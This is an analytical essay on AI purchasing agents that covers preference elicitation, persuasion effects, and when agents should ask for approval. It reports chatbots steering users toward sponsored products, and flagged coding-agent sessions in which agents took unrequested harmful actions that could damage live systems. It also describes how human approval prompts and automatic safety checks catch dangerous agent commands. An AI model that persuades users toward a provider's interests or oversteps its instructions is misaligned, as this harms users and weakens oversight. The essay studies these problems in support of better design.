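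Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. But people asked beforehand can't judge how much refunds matter if they haven't yet heard the refund terms. The agent could ask both before and after, on a plain form, and show the traveller any difference: "At first you rated refunds 3 out of 10, and now you've rated them 8. Is that because of the terms I showed you?" The traveller has a reason for the new rating if they can name the fact that changed their mind, and may want to think again if they can't.

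### Steer towards the user's goals, or steer less?

One response is that designers should accept that they will influence users and do it for the users' benefit. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that someone has to arrange the options, and should do so in a way that leaves people better off by their own judgement. An agent following this advice would put Flight C first for a traveller who had said the trip might be cancelled. This approach also suits users who would rather let the agent choose.

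The economist Robert Sugden objects that this approach assumes people have consistent preferences hidden beneath their inconsistent choices, when such preferences may not exist. His objection is strongest when people form their preferences during the conversation. If the agent talks a traveller into caring about refunds, the traveller will later judge that the refundable ticket was a good choice. The traveller's later approval therefore can't show that the agent was serving the traveller's own goals.

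Others would try to reduce the influence through balance, disclosure and time to reconsider. The evidence for the first two is not encouraging. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots were instructed to be balanced, and Salvi and colleagues' labels made little difference. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review, lists disclosing the designer's intent as one of the features that affect whether a default is legitimate, and finds that disclosure doesn't weaken the default. Well-meaning designers can therefore disclose their intent without making the default less effective, but disclosure gives people little protection from ill-intentioned designers.

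The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the argument that steering is unavoidable applies only to some kinds of steering. An agent has to list some flight first, for example, but it can do so without disparaging the flights that earn the provider nothing. In the book experiment, placing sponsored books first in the chat raised their share by about 7 percentage points over chance, and persuasion added another 34. Providers can avoid the persuasion by keeping commercial aims out of the instructions for recommendations, one of the safeguards Salvi and colleagues propose.

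When an agent presents options such as flights, it can follow the goals the user has stated and say so: "I've put the shortest waits first, because you said you hate layovers." If the user hasn't stated a goal, it can shuffle the order, preselect nothing, and describe every option in the same detail.

### Would a second look catch it?

Suppose an agent asks a user about their priorities right after a chat and again the next day. If the answers differ, the chat may have shifted the user's priorities, but people also tend to answer the same questions a little differently each time.

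Rahman and colleagues' questionnaire gives a sense of how much. The reliability of a single short version was 0.66 to 0.84, with an average of 0.76, where 1 would mean that people always got the same score. If reliability is *r*, two scores from someone who hasn't changed will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − *r*)) = √(2 × 0.24) ≈ 0.69

measured in standard deviations of people's scores. By the usual 95% standard, the two scores would have to differ by 1.96 × 0.69, or about 1.36 standard deviations, before anyone could conclude that the person had changed. The average shift after a chat was at most 0.51. A check with this threshold would flag about 11 in 100 people whose priorities had shifted by half a standard deviation, and 5 in 100 whose priorities hadn't shifted at all. This is a rough calculation, because the reliability figures are for the four broad values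 and not for the personal focus score. But a single question about refunds would probably be less reliable than a 19-item questionnaire.

A repeated question is therefore a poor way to detect a passing shift in one person. Delaying the decision can still help, because the shift may fade in the meantime even if nobody detects it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the difference from the control group disappeared after one more task, which took about six minutes. But the $1,190 fare may sell out during a delay, so delaying makes most sense for large purchases that are hard to undo.

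Waiting is less likely to undo deliberate persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong et al., 2026) had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgements. When the chatbot argued for stricter standards, the average immorality rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings did not change after neutral chats. The study was small and concerned morals rather than purchases, but it shows that some shifts last longer than a shopper would be willing to wait.

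Letting users reconsider a choice may work better if they also get new information. After Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or around one in seven of those who had kept it. The only alternative was a dollar, so more people might have changed their minds if they could have picked another book.

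Providers and outside auditors can detect shifts that no individual user could. They could ask a random half of users to rate their priorities before a chat and the other half afterwards, then compare the averages. With 1,000 people in each half, chance would typically move the difference by only about 0.045 standard deviations, so even a shift half the size of those Rahman and colleagues found would be detectable. If both halves had already seen the same facts about the flights, they could attribute the difference to the conversation.

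## Should the agent ask, or infer preferences from past choices?

Since a conversation can change what people say they want, an agent might do better to look at what they have already chosen. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. An agent could learn a lot from a traveller's last twenty bookings without asking anything.

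### Thirteen lotteries and an instruction

Ellis and Huang compared the two sources of information in their lottery experiment. Each of the 267 participants chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They spent at least a minute on the instruction and could look back at their choices. Later they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

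A careless instruction could cost participants money. Each participant earned $5 plus the result of one lottery, which the researchers drew from four sets of 13 choices. The participant had made one set, and agents had made the other three. One agent used the participant's past choices, one used the instruction, and one used whichever of the two the participant had decided to give it.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Their success depended on what they knew about the person:

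| What the agent had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is statistically clear but small, a difference of less than half a choice out of 13. It looks larger when compared with the gains over the 65% that the model got right knowing nothing about the person. The instruction added 6 points to that baseline, and the choices added 9.

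Two past choices between lotteries predicted as well as the instruction, provided neither choice was easy. When one lottery was clearly better, picking it revealed little. Similarly, a traveller who once took a flight that was both cheaper and shorter has revealed nothing about how much they value a shorter wait.

People's instructions did worse than their choices mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. Claude's descriptions worked about as well as the choices, so it was possible to describe the preferences well. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's instructions. People used words like "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude more often wrote about expected value.

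When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but GPT-5.4's own descriptions did no better than people's. When given a person's choices and an instruction that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Different agents could therefore book different flights for two travellers with the same history and instruction.

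Predictions from past choices were more accurate than predictions from the instruction for 46% of participants and less accurate for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants couldn't tell which method worked better for them. Among those for whom one method was more accurate, 56% chose to rely on the agent that used it, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A setting that lets users pick between "learn from my purchases" and "follow my instructions" would therefore do little to protect them from the less accurate method.

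The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones. Someone's past flights may predict their next flight fairly well, but they are little help in predicting which pram that person would want for a first child.

### Which question is worth asking?

When the user's history is thin, the agent has to ask, and it can choose its questions by calculation. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, set out the method clearly. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each thing the user might want. It measures its uncertainty by entropy:

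*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. For each question *q* it could ask, the agent works out how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer *y*, and averages over the answers. The expected information gain is the drop in uncertainty:

gain(*q*) = *H*(before) − Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) × *H*(after answer *y*)

The agent asks the question with the largest gain, then updates the probability of each possibility *θ* by Bayes' rule:

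*p*(*θ* | *y*, *q*) = *p*(*y* | *q*, *θ*) × *p*(*θ*) ÷ *p*(*y* | *q*)

It repeats these steps until a stopping rule tells it that it knows enough.

Suppose there are only two types of traveller. Savers are best off with the nonrefundable Flight B, hedgers are best off with the refundable Flight C, and the agent thinks each type equally likely. It can ask one of two questions, and (with invented figures) it knows how often each type says yes:

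| Question | Savers who say yes | Hedgers who say yes | Chance of a hedger after "yes" | Chance of a hedger after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is price important to you?" | 90% | 70% | 44% | 75% | 0.05 bits |
| "Would you pay $60 and wait four more hours for a full refund?" | 10% | 80% | 89% | 18% | 0.40 bits |

For the second question, the agent expects a yes 45% of the time (half of 10% plus half of 80%). A yes leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty and a no leaves 0.68. The weighted average is 0.60, so the question removes 0.40 of the original 1 bit. The question about price removes about an eighth as much, because most people of both types say yes.

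Suppose the agent stops asking questions once it is 85% sure. If the user answers yes to the refund question, it recommends Flight C. If the user answers no, it is only 82% sure that the user is a saver, so it asks another question. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong purchase would be and how disruptive another question would be.

A question can also reveal something about the user without helping the agent choose a purchase. Whether someone likes window seats doesn't matter if every flight has one available. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty about how the user would rank the available options, so a question that could not change the ranking scores zero. The system stops asking when the ranking has stayed nearly certain for several turns in a row.

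The result depends on which types of user the calculation includes. Someone flying to a funeral on Tuesday may care only about arriving by Monday night, which makes them neither a saver nor a hedger. Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between those two types, so the agent may become very sure that the person is one or the other.

### Five minutes with GPT-4

The idea of having a language model interview the user goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It then predicted their answers to new cases. The study's 388 participants were spread across the interviews and several other methods. In every setting, GPT-4 made better predictions after asking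 yes-or-no questions than after reading instructions people wrote themselves, though the difference was not always statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions.

GPT-4 chose those questions without calculating how much information each would provide. Handa and colleagues added that calculation and tested it on news articles, with about 40 people for each method. Comparisons chosen for their information gain worked better than comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. Given the same answers, the Bayesian model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did.

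Most of the later tests used simulated users. *BED-LLM* (2025) used information gain to choose questions about film tastes for 200 simulated users. They rated its recommendations higher than those from a model simply told to ask questions.

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, to find out how a simulated user liked things explained before answering a question. In 29% of the 210 combinations of model and task, the answer suited the user less well than the one the model gave without asking. The models could ask up to five questions but typically asked one or two. Asking more questions was generally associated with better results, but forcing models to ask more made them worse at mathematics. Tailoring answers also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% of problems correct by default to 61.8% when models had the user's full list of preferences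 to satisfy.

### Most people are fairly average

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called CAPE on the same kind of simulated user. CAPE learns from other users which preferences tend to go together. If someone dislikes a conversational tone, for example, it predicts that they may want formal definitions and asks about those next. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8 after five questions. A language model trained by trial and error to ask questions averaged 68.5 and tended to ask everyone the same questions.

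But a system that asked nothing and gave every user what the average user wanted scored about 75.5, so five well-chosen questions added only about 5 points. Similarly, Ellis and Huang found that 65% of choices could be predicted without any personal information. Much of a system's apparent knowledge of a user is knowledge of people in general, which will serve unusual users worst. Bose and colleagues also say that CAPE doesn't help users form preferences they haven't yet considered, so it wouldn't help the traveller who had never thought about layovers.

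### Rules the user can read

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that interviews the user and stores what it learns as a short list of plain-language rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold" or "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". CLIPR asks more questions only if its success rate drops unexpectedly.

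With simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 83% of kitchen tasks, compared with 64% for a model that carried out a GATE interview (the method from the 2023 study) and reread the transcript each time. The scores were 67% and 60% for fetching household objects, and 48% and 34% for tidying a house. Hyk and Saisubramanian then ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. CLIPR was right 84% of the time on familiar kinds of kitchen request, compared with 69.5% for GATE, and 87% of the time on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 85%. Nearly all the participants agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately. The study kept the preference profile fixed across methods, so it tests how well rules preserve a preference and can't show what happens when someone changes their mind.

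*GUIDE*, from September 2026, combines several of these ideas to recommend investments. It takes its prior from a survey of American investors and chooses among several kinds of question, asking whichever is expected to narrow the ranking most. Tiwari and colleagues tested it on five simulated investors, each with a hidden formula for scoring 75 portfolios. They measured regret, the difference in score between the best portfolio and the one the system recommended. *GUIDE*'s average regret was 0.28 after one question and 0.04 after five. Handa and colleagues' system started at 0.68, and after five questions its regret was still more than ten times *GUIDE*'s. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, which asked questions without any of these methods, came closer. *GUIDE* reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

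*GUIDE* probably did better in this test than it would with real investors, because the simulated investors' hidden formulas add up weighted features much as its own model does. Real investors' preferences may not follow such a formula. For two of the simulated investors, *GUIDE*'s recommendations started getting worse again after about the fifth question, and a simpler version that only asked for comparisons did better in the end. Tiwari and colleagues think the late questions made an already good estimate worse. An agent may therefore need a rule for when to stop asking, even if the user is willing to keep answering.

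Another approach is to train a language model to copy the questions a Bayesian agent would ask. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tried this with puzzles but found no transfer to a task left out of training. If that holds more widely, a model trained to question investors may still question travellers badly.

### Three nonrefundable tickets

The main objection to relying on past choices is that people make some of them by mistake or in ignorance, so they can't show that a preference is informed. Suppose the Melbourne traveller has bought three nonrefundable tickets without noticing the terms. An agent that learns from those purchases will predict a fourth, probably correctly, but it will also conclude that the traveller doesn't care about refunds, which may be false.

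Past choices also depend on circumstances the agent may not see. The traveller's employer may have paid for the ticket, or the other flights may have been full. A shop may have preselected the option, or the purchase may have been a gift for someone with different tastes.

Ellis and Huang's experiment avoids most of these problems, because participants could see the odds and prizes. But three-quarters of them showed at least one pattern that the standard theory of rational choice rules out. To use invented prizes as an example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The theory rules this out because the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. Some would call this an error, while others would say that certainty is worth something in itself. In either case, an agent scored on how well it predicts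 choices gains by copying the pattern.

The advantage of past choices over instructions in this experiment came partly from such people. Each extra pattern of this kind was associated with a 4.1-percentage-point drop in accuracy for the agent that read the instruction, but only a 2.6-point drop for the agent that saw the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. These people might also have disowned some of their choices if someone had pointed out the conflict. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices differ.

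Defenders of inferring preferences from past choices can reply that what people say is no more reliable. In Li, Tamkin and colleagues' study, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", so the rule was a bad summary of what the participant thought. People also describe themselves as they would like to be. If someone asks an agent for healthy groceries but orders crisps every Friday, it isn't obvious whether a good assistant should follow the request or the habit.

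Instructions can be wrong too, but that doesn't make three uninformed purchases evidence of an informed preference. Instructions and past purchases tend to fail in different ways, so each is a useful check on the other. A purchase doesn't show what the buyer knew, and an instruction leaves out cases the user didn't think of. An agent could describe the pattern, add the fact the user may have missed, and ask: "You bought the cheapest fare on your last three trips, and none of those fares was refundable. Should I keep choosing that way?"

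Claude's written descriptions make this more practical because a description can keep nearly all the predictive value of the choices, and the user can read and correct it, unlike a purchase history.

Designers have to ensure that the agent retains such corrections. CLIPR accepts a new rule only if the rule doesn't reduce its accuracy on recent decisions, which protects users from a single confused answer. But a traveller who has just learned about refund terms might ask for refundable tickets from now on, and the check could reject that rule because it conflicts with tickets the traveller recently approved. The check makes sense if preferences stay stable, as Hyk and Saisubramanian assume. An agent that also informs its users needs to distinguish a confused answer from a change of mind, and it could start by asking users for their reasons.

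### An agent that speaks for a patient

Some researchers have built agents meant to stand in for a person. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested one for advance care planning, in which people record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Relatives who make such decisions get the patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases, according to research the paper cites, and some people have no relative to ask.

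Fifteen adults in Singapore, all over 40, told an agent running on GPT-4o which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they would want resuscitation. They saw the agent's recommendation and reasons only after deciding, and said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

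That figure includes nine cases in which the participant had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched people's own earlier decisions in only 56 cases, or 75%. This is not clearly better than relatives' accuracy, because the study was small and the question had only two possible answers.

The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The agent may have raised something the person had overlooked, making the second answer better informed, or a fluent list of reasons may simply have persuaded them. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an agent that argues for resuscitation and others an agent that argues against it. If both groups adopted their agent's view, their agreement would be weak evidence of what they wanted. Until then, agreement after the fact is a poor measure of how well a proxy represents someone's wishes, because an agent that could persuade anyone to accept any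 choice would score 100%.

During the session, nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one preference they had given the agent, usually about goals of care or about pain and cost. A proxy built from a single interview would have missed these changes.

### "Very, very cleverly captured"

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied what happens when people help build the agent that represents them. Twelve people in the UK filled in a long survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and tried out the agent on questions about household energy. When they disagreed with an answer, Fell added their explanation to the description and ran the question again.

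Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed afterwards that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave new scenarios to the people and the agents separately, some agents leaned the same way as their person every time, and others almost never did.

The agents' errors followed a pattern. Agents never answered that they neither supported nor opposed a proposal, though people sometimes did. They also gave strong opinions more often than people, and talked about principles such as choice and transparency where people talked about a sick child or a television programme. In a scenario about slowing down electric car charging when there was little renewable power, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. Agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed, so the personal description may have had little to do with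 their success there.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. During the interview, participants saw the agent corrected until it gave a suitable answer, so the tests usually ended well. People tend to believe that vague, flattering statements describe them in particular, and to value things they helped to make. Participants may also have preferred the agent's more public-spirited answers to their own. One participant liked the idea of making cheaper energy for poorer households depend on when they used it, because this might stop them sitting and watching television all day. The agent pointed out that such households can find it hard to change their routines. The participant then agreed, and said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

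That may be the effect of flattery, but the participant may also have learned something. As Fell notes, few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so their survey answers aren't a fixed standard for judging the agent. The errors that all the agents shared are stronger evidence of a problem, because a different person had supposedly shaped each one, and no participant could see the other eleven. The study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that taking part caused the extra trust. It shows only that participants' trust was high even though the agents' accuracy wasn't.

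Fell suggests limiting an agent to actions for which it has shown that its choices match the user's. A shopping agent, for example, could privately predict the user's next twenty choices before making any of its own, then show the user its score next to that of an agent that knew nothing about them. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a user who saw only "74% correct" would have given the agent too much credit, since a stranger's agent got 65%. The user should also see the important facts, such as the refund terms, before making each of the twenty choices. Otherwise a high score could mean only that the agent has learned to repeat the user's mistakes.

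## When should the agent stop and ask, and what makes an approval informed?

Even an agent that predicts its user's choices well will be unsure about some purchases. It can act on its best guess or interrupt the user, and either may have serious drawbacks. Decision theory offers a way to compare the two options.

### A $2 question about a $200 mistake

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting. An agent should ask a question when that gain outweighs the burden of asking.

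If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne, an agent that doesn't check with them first will buy Flight A ($1,100, with a 19-hour wait) instead of Flight B ($1,190, with a 3-hour wait). Let *p* be the chance that the traveller minds the wait enough to prefer B, *L* the loss to such a traveller from ending up with A, and *c* the loss from the interruption. We assume for now that a traveller who minds the wait will say so when asked.

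If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, it buys the right flight either way, and the traveller loses only *c*. So the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the traveller minds the extra 16 hours, and would pay $290 to avoid them if so. Flight B costs only $90 more, so a traveller who minds is $200 worse off with A. If losing half a minute and a train of thought is as bad as losing $2, the agent should ask, because the expected loss from not asking is 0.30 × $200, or $60. The break-even chance is *c*/*L*, or $2/$200, which is 1%, so the agent should skip the question only if it is more than 99% sure that the traveller doesn't mind.

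With other invented figures, the answer changes:

| Situation | Chance of a mistake | Loss if so | Expected loss without asking | Decision if asking costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A, nonrefundable | 30% | $200 | $60 | Ask |
| Flight A, if the airline allowed free cancellation for 24 hours | 30% | $5 | $1.50 | Buy, then tell the traveller |
| The same, but one traveller in five misses the deadline | 30% | $44 | $13.20 | Ask |
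| A $12 lunch on the wrong bread | 30% | $3 | $0.90 | Order |
| A flight that might land too late for a wedding | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | Ask |

In the third row, four travellers in five lose $5 worth of time cancelling and rebooking, and the fifth loses the full $200, so the average loss is $44. Free cancellation helps only people who find out in time what the agent bought. An agent that relies on it should send a message giving the 19-hour wait and the deadline for cancelling, because a traveller who reads only "Your flight is booked" wouldn't know there was a reason to cancel.

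Nobody can put an exact dollar value on a night on an airport bench, but the agent rarely needs one to decide whether to ask. In the first row, asking is worthwhile unless the loss is below about $7.

### Doing nothing is also an option

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software that offers unrequested help. LookOut, a Microsoft Research system, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The system was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

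For each choice, Horvitz weights the value of the two possible outcomes by their probability. For acting, where *u* is the value of an outcome, this gives

expected value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

The same calculation for asking and for doing nothing gives two more figures, and the system picks the option with the highest. Horvitz scores outcomes from 0 to 1, but losses in dollars work just as well. Suppose an agent that has booked a flight wonders whether to add a $40 airport transfer:

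| | User wants the transfer | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Book it | $0 | $40 |
| Ask | $2 | $2 |
| Do nothing | $20 | $0 |

Asking costs $2. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $20 × *p*, which is less than $2 if *p* is below 10%. Booking has an expected loss of $40 × (1 − *p*), which is less than $2 if *p* is above 95%. Between those two thresholds, the agent should ask.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If free cancellation cuts the loss from an unwanted transfer to $5, the agent should book whenever it is more than 60% sure. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption costs $10, it should ask only when *p* is between 50% and 75%. Horvitz describes similar shifts. Unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, and missing help is worse when they are in a hurry. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

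Two other features of LookOut would suit a purchasing agent. When it couldn't determine the time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing an hour, which Horvitz calls "doing less" but doing it correctly. Similarly, an agent unsure about Flight A could hold the fare, if the airline allows that, and leave the payment for later. When the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while and then disappeared without scheduling anything, and a purchasing agent should likewise treat silence as a refusal.

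When LookOut guessed wrong, it put an unwanted calendar on the screen, so rough estimates were good enough. Horvitz reports no experiment on whether users did better with these thresholds than with a simpler rule.

### Questions that don't help and losses nobody expects

The first formula assumed that a traveller who minds the wait will say so. The traveller who has never thought about layovers might hear "Is a layover all right?", picture two hours and a coffee, and say yes. If *q* is the chance that someone who minds will reveal it in reply, asking is worthwhile when

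*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

With *q* at 20%, the vague question is worth $12. It passes the test, but the traveller still faces $48 of the original $60 expected loss. If the agent instead mentions the 19 hours and the $90 fare difference, *q* might rise to 90%, making the question worth $54. Under these assumptions, including those details adds $42, which is more than the $12 gained by asking the vague question. An agent can compare possible questions by their information gain, but that calculation also depends on the user being able to answer.

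Losses the agent doesn't foresee are harder to handle. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI tools have accidentally steered shoppers towards shops that scammers created with AI. An agent that mistakes a fake shop for a real one will estimate the chance of a mistake as near zero, so under the rule it will go ahead. Asking "Shall I buy from this shop?" may not help either, because the user probably knows less about the shop than the agent does. The agent would do better to look for evidence itself, such as how long the shop has existed.

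Overconfidence also causes trouble in ordinary purchases, and the rule fails worst when the agent is confidently wrong. If an agent is 99.5% sure that the traveller doesn't mind the wait, it expects to lose $1 by not asking. But if it is right only 90% of the time when it is that sure, the expected loss is actually $20.

Some requests for approval should therefore not depend on the agent's estimates. A provider could require one before any nonrefundable purchase over a certain price, or before the first purchase from an unfamiliar seller. Such rules will produce some unnecessary questions, but they will catch mistakes that the agent can't predict. They also limit a provider that earns a fee on each sale, since it has a reason to overestimate how much its users hate interruptions.

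### Do agents ask too much or too little?

In the COSHOP shopping benchmark, GPT-5.2 often stopped asking early, yet still used some of its questions to confirm things the user had already said. Replacing those redundant questions would have helped users more than changing how many it asked.

COSHOP's simulated shoppers never got tired of answering, though, so the benchmark can show that a model missed something useful but not that a person would have found another question worth answering.

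People probably differ in how much interruption they will accept. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can adapt to such differences. It defines 31 settings for how a user might like an agent to behave, including how often it should ask for confirmation, how it should handle errors and how fast it should go. GPT-4.1 plays a user who has one of these preferences and shows it only through the way they talk. The agent either reads an earlier conversation with hints about the preference and is told to infer it, or gets only general instructions.

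With the earlier conversation, the average score for fitting the user's preferences rose 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, and the average score for the user's experience rose 7.6%. Gemini 3 Flash improved its fit by a full point and Kimi K2 by only 0.14, so the ability to adapt varied a lot between models. The models also completed their tasks slightly more accurately.

The judges were the same four language models that took the test. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with the models' scores, depending on the measure. This is reasonable evidence that a model can pick up how often someone likes to confirm things, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show how many people want each style.

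A user's dislike of confirmations should change *c* in the formula but not *L*. If an impatient user finds each prompt as bad as losing $10, the agent should stop asking about bread and minor trade-offs. It should still ask about Flight A, where the expected loss is $60.

Surveys suggest that many people want control at the moment of payment. *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 63% of 1,000 online shoppers were interested in trying an AI shopping agent, but only 4% wanted AI help when paying. The survey came from PayPal and Commerce, which stand to gain from AI shopping and would have hoped for a higher figure. Still, people may later accept what they turn down in a survey, and millions have already set up Muse.

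### Volunteering what nobody asked

When the user lacks a fact, an agent may need to tell them something rather than ask a question. *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three gaps that correspond closely to the three Melbourne travellers. A user may have left out a detail they know is missing, hold an assumption they haven't put into words, or be unaware that a consideration exists. Clarifying questions can deal with the first two. The traveller who assumed the ticket was flexible has the third.

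The PROPER system uses two models. The first, trained on examples of successful help, lists points that matter for the task but that the user hasn't raised. A ranking step then picks a limited number of them, favouring those the model is confident about and dropping near-duplicates. The second model adds the chosen points to an ordinary draft answer, with instructions to prefer short additions to full rewrites and to ask at most one clarifying question.

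Kaur and colleagues tried this with two small language models on medical questions, programming problems and Amazon shopping. GPT-5 judged the answers from PROPER better than those from the same model alone in 75% to 93% of cases. For both models, the advantage was largest in shopping and smallest in programming, where the problem statement usually includes everything that matters.

The scoring favoured PROPER, since GPT-5 had instructions to reward answers that covered such gaps, which is what PROPER is designed to do. PROPER also only wrote answers and made no purchases, so the test can't show whether a person would have noticed the added fact and chosen differently. But the approach is attractive for purchases, because a traveller can read "This ticket is nonrefundable" in two seconds and doesn't have to reply, which takes less effort than answering almost any question.

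### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Once an agent has decided what to do, it often asks for approval. The best figures on how people respond come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

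According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A 97% approval rate could come from careless users, or from careful ones if about 97% of the requests are harmless. To find out which, someone has to insert a request that users should reject.

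Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers were working on somebody else's code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start, which could explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. But even a catch rate three times as high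 would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

Such an approval gives almost no extra reason to trust a request. Suppose that 5% of requests are bad, and that people approve 97% of the good ones and 86.4% of the bad ones, the latter being the rate among Anthropic's testers. About 4.5% of the approved requests would still be bad.

If fatigue does cause the decline, each unnecessary request also makes the next one less useful. If a $1,000 mistake turns up after 50 trivial requests, a user who would have caught it 17% of the time now catches it 5% of the time. That adds $120 to the expected loss, or $2.40 per trivial request. An agent that counts only the seconds a user spends clicking will underestimate *c*.

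### Two different reasons to ask

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers caught six of the 116 it let through. Adding human approval to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. In August, the check became the default on several Claude Code plans. It prompts the user for manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

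Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was serious enough to damage a live system. The rate was 2.4% in flagged sessions with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

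A check of this kind works because wiping a company's database is bad for nearly everyone. No general check could detect that a particular traveller dreads a night in an airport. A provider that uses software to judge whether an action is safe can save the user's attention for deciding whether it is what they want.

People may also take more care when there is more to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. That suggests they read plans, but they might reject one because it contains an error, because they prefer another approach, or because they have thought of something to add. Anthropic planted its dangerous requests among single commands, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would catch a mistake in a plan. An agent that presents a holiday as one plan, with flights, hotel and transfers together, would probably get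 a more considered answer than one that asks for 30 approvals, but the user might miss refund terms that appear on the second page.

### What the traveller should see

Bansal and colleagues list 12 challenges for communication between people and agents, several of which are relevant here. Users need to know what an agent is about to do and what side effects it might have, and they need a way to check the agent's understanding, all at a suitable level of detail. These proposals are based on experience with building agents, and the list does not include tests of particular messages.

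For a purchase, a request could cover five things:

| What to show | For Flight A | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "Buy one seat on Flight A" | Anthropic's testers could read the action, and most still approved a dangerous one |
| The full cost | "$1,100, including taxes" | No direct test |
| The assumption | "I assumed you'd accept a 19-hour wait, because you asked for the cheapest" | Hedges in the first person made people follow fewer wrong answers in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment |
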